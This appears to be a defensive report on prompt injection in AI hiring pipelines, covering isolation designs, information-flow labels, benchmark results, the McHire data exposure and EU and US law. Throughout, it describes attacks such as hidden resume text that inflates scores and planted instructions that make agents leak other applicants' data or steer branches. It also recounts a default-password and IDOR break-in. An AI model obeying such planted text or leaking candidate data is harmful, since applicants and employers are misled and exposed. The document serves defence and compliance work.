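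Hidden text in a resume could also add a plausible criterion that favours the applicant. The payroll employer can guard against this by keeping its criteria in a fixed list and having the scorer rate only those. That wouldn't help if the hidden text falsely claims that the applicant knows an accounting program, because the program may be on the list. The employer has to find that text by comparing the file with the visible page, or check at the interview whether the applicant can use the software.

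## Can the pipeline be built so that a successful injection does little harm?

An employer can build its pipeline so that an applicant who takes control of one model call gains very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The model's output, including any links or instructions in it, must also be harmless.

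Detectors and training make a model less likely to obey planted text. Designers can also assume that it sometimes will, and build the pipeline to limit the resulting harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend agents built for one application. Resume screening suits such agents better than much office work, because an employer usually asks the same questions about every applicant.

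### Separating reading from acting

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format, and another step combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and returns yes or no for whether it contains an invoice. An injection in a file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files. The combining step can be ordinary software, or a model with tools if software first checks that each answer has the right form, such as a number.

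*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general arrangement. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model extracts an email address, ordinary software stores the address as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can output an instruction to send a message to that variable, and the software fills in the address when it sends the message.

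With plan-then-execute, a model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside material. If a recruiter asks it to send today's interview schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and email the manager. Text that an applicant planted in a calendar entry can't add another action, but it can change what the email says.

### Four designs for a resume screener

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to an assistant that ranks applicants, compares them and answers questions about their resumes. The baseline design puts all the resumes in one prompt. This takes no effort from the recruiter, but the design is highly vulnerable to planted text, and the researchers expect a model to handle no more than a few dozen resumes well.

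A safer design doesn't show the resumes to the language model. The model turns the recruiter's question and the job requirements into search queries, and the software returns the resumes most similar to those queries. Instructions planted in a resume don't affect this search, but text copied from the job advertisement still does. The recruiter can also rank resumes only by similarity. If the employer adds a model that summarises the best matches, planted instructions work again, and an applicant who copies the public advertisement has a good chance of getting a resume into that group.

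The map-reduce design works with any criteria. A model writes the criteria from the advertisement, and then a separate, isolated model call reads each resume and either scores it or fills in a form with entries such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary software sorts the results. An applicant can still get a better score with false claims or with an instruction that the isolated call obeys, but can't change another applicant's score or form. Other applicants can still be harmed, because anyone who cheats their way into the top ten pushes somebody else out.

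None of this gives the recruiter a written comparison. To produce one, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a privileged model write a template, such as a sentence saying that one applicant has a certain number of years more experience than the others. The privileged model also writes a small program to calculate that number. Quarantined models, each reading one resume, supply the figures. Getting a good template may take the recruiter some work. An applicant can still make a quarantined model report 20 years of experience instead of two, and the comparison will then present the false difference as fact.

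Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the recruiter where in the resume each value came from, which could be especially useful against hidden text. If the recruiter clicks an accounting certificate and the software highlights a blank part of the page, the recruiter has reason to suspect that the applicant hid text there.

### The payroll pipeline rebuilt

The payroll employer could use map-reduce for its parser and scorer, and pair a privileged model with a quarantined one for its assistant. Its mailer could use another of the six patterns, the action selector, in which a model only picks from a list of actions the developer wrote in advance.

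| Stage | What reads the material | What it can produce | What a successful injection could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | A quarantined model reads one resume | Years of payroll experience from 0 to 50, and yes or no for each program and certificate on the employer's list | Falsify that applicant's own entries |
| Scorer | Ordinary software reads the entries and the employer's private weights | A score from 0 to 100 | Nothing directly, but false entries raise the score |
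| Applicant database | Ordinary software stores contact details, entries, scores and original files | Entries and scores for the assistant, and original text only for a person or a quarantined model | Nothing directly |
| Recruiter's assistant | A privileged model reads the recruiter's question and the names of the fields, and a quarantined model reads one resume or transcript at a time | Sorted lists and completed templates, displayed as plain text | Falsify that applicant's own part of an answer |
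| Mailer | A quarantined model reads one email from an applicant | One of six fixed replies, which ordinary software sends to the address on the application form | Get the applicant a different fixed reply |

Software has to enforce these formats, because planted text can override a prompt that asks for a number. The software can reject any answer that isn't a number in the right range, or use constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating anything outside the permitted format.

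Names are free text, so they need some care. Applicants can type their names and contact details into a form, and the models can work with applicant numbers instead. Ordinary software then adds the name when it displays a list or sends an email.

With this design, the resume attack on the open-source hiring agent would fail at the parser, which no longer has a free-text field. The polite email asking for the job offer would also fail, because the mailer can't open the confidential version. At most, the applicant would get the fixed reply with the public advertisement.

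The employer gives up quite a lot. The parser no longer writes a summary, although the scorer can still list the entries behind a score. The assistant can't browse the web or draft emails, and the mailer passes unusual questions to a recruiter. These restrictions don't stop the most common trick, since a false skill hidden in a résumé still gets a "yes".

### How much data fits in a score

A fixed output format limits how much a hijacked model can reveal, but doesn't reduce it to zero. An output with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits. A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, takes 29.9 bits. An outsider would therefore need to see at least five scores to recover one Social Security number.

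| Output the outsider sees | Possible values | Bits, at most | Outputs needed for a nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation or rejection | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| One of six fixed replies | 6 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 1 |

An outsider who needs five scores to carry a phone number can apply under five invented names. If one model scored all 400 resumes in a single prompt, planted text could make it hide another applicant's number in those five scores. The outsider would still have to see the scores, which most employers don't show to applicants.

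Parsing each resume in a separate call protects the data much better than the narrow output format does. The parser in the rebuilt pipeline receives only one resume, so a hijacked call could reveal only what the outsider had already written. With separate calls in place, the format mainly keeps injected instructions from reaching later stages.

The employer's secrets should also be kept out of the parser's prompt. If the prompt contained the private scoring weights, an outsider could plant text that made one of the parser's answers depend on a weight, and so learn a little about the weights from each application. The rebuilt parser gets only the questions, and ordinary software applies the weights. Applicants might still work out something about the weights from who gets an interview, but they can do that with any employer.

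### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for designs like this one. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers harmful changes that send no data out, such as deleting a record.

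The original payroll assistant had all three properties. The rebuilt one reads applicants' text and can access candidate data, but it can't write to the database, fetch a page or send an email. Meta would also let an agent send messages without approval if the messages could go only to trusted recipients.

An employer could easily misapply the rule by checking each stage separately. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but that session can load a summary that another model wrote from a resume. The employer has to count that summary as untrustworthy input, however many sessions it has passed through.

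The rule also does little for fairness. Meta says it doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. In hiring, a false recommendation can keep another applicant from getting the job, so an employer that follows the rule perfectly still has to deal with that risk.

### Labels that follow the data

Some ordinary requests need all three properties. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to email the payroll manager a comparison of the three best applicants, and says that the manager's address is in the vacancy notes. A privileged model could turn the request into this plan:

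```
best = top_three(scores)
text = quarantined_model("compare these applicants", best)
address = quarantined_model("find the manager's address", notes)
send_email(address, text)
```

Willison uses a similar example to show a gap in the dual-model pattern. If someone has pasted an applicant's email into the notes, text planted in that email could make the quarantined model return the applicant's address instead of the manager's. The software would then send the comparison to the applicant, even though the privileged model never read the planted text.

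CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, closes this gap. Its privileged model writes a program much like the one above, in a restricted version of Python. According to TechSpot, a secure interpreter runs the program and traces where each piece of data came from. It can then block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) explains that every value carries a label with its origin and who may access it, and that the software checks a policy before each use of a tool.

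Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for such labels formally and built a system called FIDES (unrelated to the FIDS training method). Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read *z*:

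readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the recruiter and the manager may read every application, but each applicant may read only their own. Then only the recruiter and the manager may read a comparison of applicants 17 and 58, and the software would not send it to either applicant on its own authority. The rule also prevents leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* uses the same calculation to stop an agent from accidentally including one colleague's confidential sales figures in a reply to another.

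The policy for outgoing messages can allow exceptions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a message if every recipient may read its contents or if the decision to send it came only from trusted material. The policy can also require a trusted address. The recruiter could therefore still reject applicant 17 after comparing all 400, because the recruiter made that decision. The message to the planted address would fail both tests, because the address came from untrusted notes and its owner isn't allowed to read the comparison.

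CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, while FIDES chooses one step at a time and so can respond more freely to what it finds. FIDES can also read a variable's contents, but if they are untrusted, its whole context becomes untrusted and it loses access to sensitive actions. It can avoid this by asking the quarantined model for a yes or no, which the policy may allow because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can hold, so the labels account for the number of bits in an output.

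The guarantee covers data that ends up in a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant opened an applicant's portfolio only when the score was above 80, the applicant could infer a score above 80 from a visit in the web server's log. Tallam and Miller add that a program that makes one web request for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who can count the requests. Timing and error messages can leak information in similar ways.

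### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table leaves out attacks that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successful and averages the share of tasks completed across the four simulated workplaces.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
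| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent, but they also prevented it from completing some tasks. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of those tasks, though FIDES still completed far fewer than an agent with no protection. It did better with o1, a model that reasons before acting, so the gap may keep shrinking as models improve. A secure agent should refuse some of the lost tasks anyway, such as reading a file and carrying out banking instructions in it.

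The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place an attack could come from. An employer has no list of the fields attackers will use. If it labelled resumes as untrusted but forgot the notes that recruiters paste emails into, the policy would let text planted in those notes through without warning.

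Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair because companies often require a person to approve every consequential action. Labels can make many of those approvals unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask every time could complete only 24% of the AgentDojo tasks without an approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for their new system, Prudentia. Prudentia tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

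With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). These figures assume that people approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones, an assumption that should be a little more realistic when they get fewer requests.

### Labels in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the article's example, an agent obeys instructions planted in a public bug report, opens a private file and tries to post the contents as a public comment. The software blocks the comment because the agent's context now contains private data, so the model doesn't have to notice the attack.

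By default, the software also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one. A developer still has to label each source of data, and the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. This default is dangerous for an employer, because a single unlabeled connection to the applicant database could let in planted text and leak candidate data. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default.

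Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's connector for agents. The connector labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. That is reasonable for code, but treating private material as trusted would fail in hiring. Strangers wrote much of what is in a private applicant database, so its records need to be labeled private and untrusted.

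*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes enforcement at a lower level, in a small operating-system kernel called seL4. The agent runs in an isolated compartment and can reach a function only through a channel the developer has set up. The researchers grant each task the functions in AgentDojo's reference solution, then use a script to simulate an attacker with full control of the agent. An employer could list in advance the functions a screening pipeline needs, but this would be harder for an assistant that has to handle whatever a recruiter asks.

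### Recruiters who want more than a form

The best objection to all these designs is that they remove the flexibility recruiters buy language models for. A recruiter may want a paragraph about an applicant's career, or may want an assistant to work out what each unanswered email needs and deal with it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) quantify this objection in *AgentDyn*. They point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, which makes systems that plan in advance look better than they are. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each also includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a web page's request to log in before paying. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection.

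| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55% | 9% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise the plan | 30% | 1% |
| Tool Filter, which chooses the tools in advance | 8% | 4% |
| Progent, which updates the agent's permissions | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score is therefore uninformative here, because an agent that did nothing would score the same. But the choice of tasks almost guaranteed these failures, since every task required what CaMeL forbids. Some of the same researchers developed DRIFT, which did best among the systems that restrict an agent's actions.

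Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. A 9% success rate against one widely known attack is hardly reassuring for an employer worried about data theft, because an outsider can keep applying.

A plan can allow for some surprises if it includes branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. This would suit an employer whose applicant tracking system has no other way to connect an agent. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

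Attackers couldn't add actions to these plans, but they could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could get the agent to click through to a malicious site. An applicant who falsely claims to have a certificate does much the same to a plan that invites people with the certificate and rejects everyone else.

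Screening needs little of this flexibility. The steps for checking 400 resumes against a fixed list of questions are the same whatever the resumes contain, so the rebuilt parser and scorer lose little when those steps are fixed in advance. AgentDyn's results are much more relevant to the recruiter's assistant.

A quarantined model can also write the recruiter a free-text summary of a single applicant, provided that the recruiter's screen shows it as plain text, without images or links, and no other model reads it. The summary may be as misleading as the letter recommending the supermarket cashier for a data science job, but it can't contain another applicant's details or pass instructions to the mailer. The recruiter could still defeat the design by pasting the summary into a different assistant.

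For open-ended work, Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a piece of untrusted text, after which the agent may act on it freely. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is risky in hiring because a recruiter who looks at a resume and endorses it has seen only the visible page, while the agent also receives any hidden text. The software would have to show the recruiter the extracted text, or give the agent only what the recruiter saw.

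## How can an employer limit the damage, and what does the law require?

An employer can limit what an injection exposes with ordinary permissions and settings, which apply whatever the model does. Mintz and the Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* both advise giving AI tools only the data and permissions a task needs. EU law already requires much of this, although its rules specific to AI in recruitment don't apply until December 2027.

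### Limits on access, storage and sending

| Measure | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's record per task | Text planted in one record can't fetch the others | The assistant can't answer open questions about the whole pool |
| No names or contact details in scoring | The scorer has no contact details to leak | Software may miss some identifiers or delete useful information |
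| Short retention | Deleted records can't leak, and instructions stored in them disappear | The employer loses its pool of past applicants and some evidence for lawsuits |
| List of permitted outbound addresses | Web requests and emails to unknown addresses | The assistant can't open most portfolios, and someone has to maintain the list |
| No automatic loading of images | Data written into an image address | Answers contain no pictures |
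| Fixed reply templates | Private text copied into a reply | Unusual questions wait for a person |
| Logs | None, but they help the employer trace a leak | The logs are another store of candidate data to protect |

The first limit would help the payroll employer most, because its assistant can search all 400 records. When the recruiter opens applicant 17's page, the database should refuse the assistant's requests for anyone else's record. Telling the assistant in its prompt to look only at applicant 17 is too weak, because planted text could override that instruction. Limiting the assistant to the recruiter's own permissions wouldn't help either, because the recruiter is allowed to open every record. The rebuilt pipeline's isolated model calls would still allow comparisons between applicants.

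The rebuilt pipeline replaces names and contact details with applicant numbers. This is easy for details typed into a form but less reliable for a resume, where a name may also appear in a portfolio URL or a reference. A work history alone can identify someone, such as the only payroll manager at a small company. The mailer still needs the real email address, so the replacement protects only the stages that can work without that address.

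How long an employer keeps applications determines how many an outsider could steal. If the employer fills ten similar vacancies a year, it has 12,000 applications after three years, but never more than about 2,000 if it deletes them after six months. Deletion has to cover copies in search indexes, the assistant's memory and the vendor's systems. It does not protect recent applicants, whose data the employer still holds.

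The list of addresses the system is allowed to contact should be as narrow as possible, and someone has to check that no listed domain has expired, as one had in ForcedLeak. The mailer has to be able to write to every applicant, including dishonest ones, so the employer also needs fixed replies, or at least replies written by a stage that can't see anyone else's data.

Turning off images is probably the least disruptive measure, since recruiters rarely need pictures in an assistant's answer. The setting has to apply everywhere the text appears, including email notifications and chat apps that automatically fetch a preview of each link.

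A useful log records which documents each model call received, what it produced, and the full address and contents of every outgoing request. If an odd sentence appears in an email, the employer can then trace it back through the match report and the record to one resume. The assistant shouldn't be able to read or edit the log, because planted text could make it leak the log's contents or remove evidence of the attack. Ohio Employer Law Blog advises an employer that finds an injection to stop the affected process, preserve the logs, and work out what the AI accessed, disclosed, changed or recommended.

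### When a recruiter's approval helps

Mintz calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard but gives no evidence for ranking it first. Review works against clumsy injections; anyone who read the recruiting email with the flan recipe before it went out would have noticed something wrong. Ohio Employer Law Blog tells employers to look for output that doesn't fit the task, strangely enthusiastic recommendations, unexplained conclusions, and unexpected requests for information or permissions.

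More fluent output, such as the letter recommending a supermarket cashier for a data science job, is harder to catch. The reviewer in Takano's experiment had a list of each applicant's true qualifications and still missed many of the invented claims.

People also tend to follow recommendations they are free to reject. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among applicants with and without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers studied racial bias, not injection, but a recruiter is in much the same position when nothing on the screen shows that someone has manipulated a ranking.

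A long queue makes careful checking less likely. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each of 400 drafts needs 20 hours. At 15 seconds each, the recruiter finishes in under two hours but can't compare a draft with the records behind it.

A recruiter who approves a shortlist of ten also doesn't see the person in eleventh place, who may have been pushed off the list by an applicant using hidden text. The employer could have someone read a random sample of the rejected resumes, or have recruiters note their own opinion of a resume before they see its score. Both checks reduce the time the software saves.

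Software can do part of the check better than a tired recruiter. Before a draft goes to applicant 17, it can search the text for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the other 399 applicants and hold the draft if it finds any. The recruiter could then concentrate on the few drafts it holds. Common names would cause false alarms, and an attacker could evade the search by having the model spell out the digits of a phone number.

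### The McHire exposure

In June 2025, two security researchers found that they could read the records of people who had applied for jobs at McDonald's, without using prompt injection. McHire, the recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, has applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe what they did in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

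The researchers first tried to inject instructions into Olivia and failed. The bot seemed to be limited to preset responses "or something similar". This is some evidence that fixed replies help prevent injection, but it comes from one brief attempt, and the researchers could only guess why it failed. They had first noticed McHire through Reddit complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers, which fixed replies may have caused.

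They then found a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and watched how the site fetched their application. The request contained an applicant number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered it, the server sent them the details of a real applicant.

Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The server checked that the visitor had logged in, but not whether the account was allowed to see the requested record. Carroll and Curry could get applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and answers. They could also get a token for logging in as the applicant, which exposed the raw chat.

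In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai confirmed the weak password and the flaw but described a smaller exposure. It said that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of them with personal information, and that most records in the system contained none. The researchers said that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. If Paradox.ai is right, fewer than half of the roughly 64 million records contained personal data. The number of people affected could still be very large, although some probably applied more than once.

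Paradox also said that only the researchers had viewed applicants' information, and that its records showed nobody else had accessed the test account. But Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used the flaw. Checking the test account alone therefore can't rule out earlier misuse through another account. Paradox would need logs of which records each account had requested.

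The test account had been unused since 2019, and Paradox's penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had missed the flaw. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the company announced in February 2019 that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Paradox told Krebs that it did not hold its contractors to its own standards at the time. Krebs also found that in June 2025, malware on a Paradox developer's device stole passwords, including a seven-digit one used for the accounts of several other large employers. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

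An employer therefore shouldn't treat a vendor's certificate as proof that its applicants' data is safe. It can test this directly by logging in as a recruiter for one vacancy and requesting a record from another. The same test matters for injection, because planted text can make an assistant do what Carroll and Curry did and request the wrong applicant number. A server that checks permissions on every request will block both attempts.

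### Duties under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In hiring, the employer is normally the controller and the software vendor a processor.

Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and lets the employer keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. This gives the employer a legal reason to show the scorer one record without contact details, and to delete old applications. The law still applies after the names are removed if the employer can match the applicant numbers to people.

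Article 32 requires both the employer and the vendor to have security appropriate to the risk and to test it regularly. The law doesn't mention prompt injection, but by late 2026 an employer would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. A leak doesn't automatically mean the employer broke the law, but the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was appropriate, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency.

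A personal data breach includes unauthorised disclosure and unlawful alteration, so an injection that emails one applicant's details to another would count. The employer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk (GDPR.eu, *Art. 33 GDPR*). A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the employer without undue delay. If the risk to applicants is high, the employer generally has to tell them too. Without good logs, an employer may not discover the breach or be able to tell whose data was leaked.

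These deadlines may change. The European Commission has proposed allowing 96 hours and requiring notice only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but they still had to negotiate with Parliament. The limit remains 72 hours until the EU adopts a new law.

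Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists recruitment among the main examples. An employer may still fall under this rule if a recruiter clicks "approve" on every recommendation. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

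### The AI Act's rules for recruitment

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

These duties may apply even when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision. The payroll employer's scorer would probably qualify, because the recruiter uses its scores to decide whom to interview.

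The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protection must cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and confidentiality attacks.

The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction to raise a score fits the first category and an attempt to steal other applicants' data fits the second. An invented skill in white text is less clear, since the model may have made no mistake. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no maximum attack success rate, so the delayed standards matter a good deal to anyone trying to comply.

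The provider, the company that develops the system, must meet Article 15. An employer that builds its own pipeline and puts it into use is also a provider. An employer that buys a system is a deployer and has lighter duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell applicants that it uses AI to help make decisions about them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a description of what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened.

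Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* quotes an exception where other EU or national law provides otherwise. An employer can reduce the conflict between keeping logs and deleting resumes early by logging applicant numbers and document references instead of whole resumes. But if it deletes the resume before anyone discovers the leak, it may be able to tell from the log which document caused the leak, but not what that document contained.

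Many existing systems may be exempt from these rules for years. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system already in use on December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The GDPR has no such exemption, so it is the more important law for most private employers until the high-risk duties apply to their systems.

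### US duties

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. All 50 states require businesses to notify people of certain data breaches, but most of these laws cover only some kinds of data, typically a name combined with a Social Security number, driver's licence number or financial account details. If an outsider stole the names, phone numbers and interview notes of 400 applicants, the employer would therefore have no duty to notify them in many states. An EU employer would normally have to report the same theft. This is partly why it mattered that, according to Paradox, the McHire flaw exposed no Social Security numbers.

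The main laws on automated hiring deal with discrimination and transparency, not prompt injection. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain screening tools independently audited for bias no more than a year before using them, and to notify applicants at least ten business days before use. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

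Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, so they can't protect it by deleting it sooner. They can still move old records to an archive that the assistant can't search, which gives much of the same protection against injection as deletion.

### Employer or vendor

Under the GDPR, applicants can claim compensation from the employer if its unlawful processing harmed them. They can also claim from the vendor if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, an applicant can recover the full amount from either, and whichever company pays can then claim the other's share from it. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. A vendor that rents its model from another company is still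 liable to the employer for that subcontractor's failures.

Responsibility therefore depends partly on who controlled the setting that failed. If the vendor's server didn't check permissions, as at McHire, the vendor would be the obvious one to blame. An employer that had connected the assistant to its whole database and turned off approvals would have much less reason to blame the vendor. Regulators can fine either one up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for security or notification failures.

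US state laws usually require the business that owns the data to notify the people affected, and the vendor to notify that business. The law is less settled on who is responsible for a biased or manipulated verdict. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a discrimination claim could proceed against a maker of screening software on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

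AI Magazine (2025) reports that after the McHire incident, Paradox's chief legal officer said "We own this", while McDonald's said it was disappointed. McDonald's also said it had ordered Paradox to fix the problem immediately, according to Communications of the ACM. Neither statement settles who would have had to pay if someone had stolen the data. An employer should settle that in the contract, along with how quickly the vendor must report a breach and hand over its logs. Without those logs, the employer may be unable to tell the authority or the applicants what happened.
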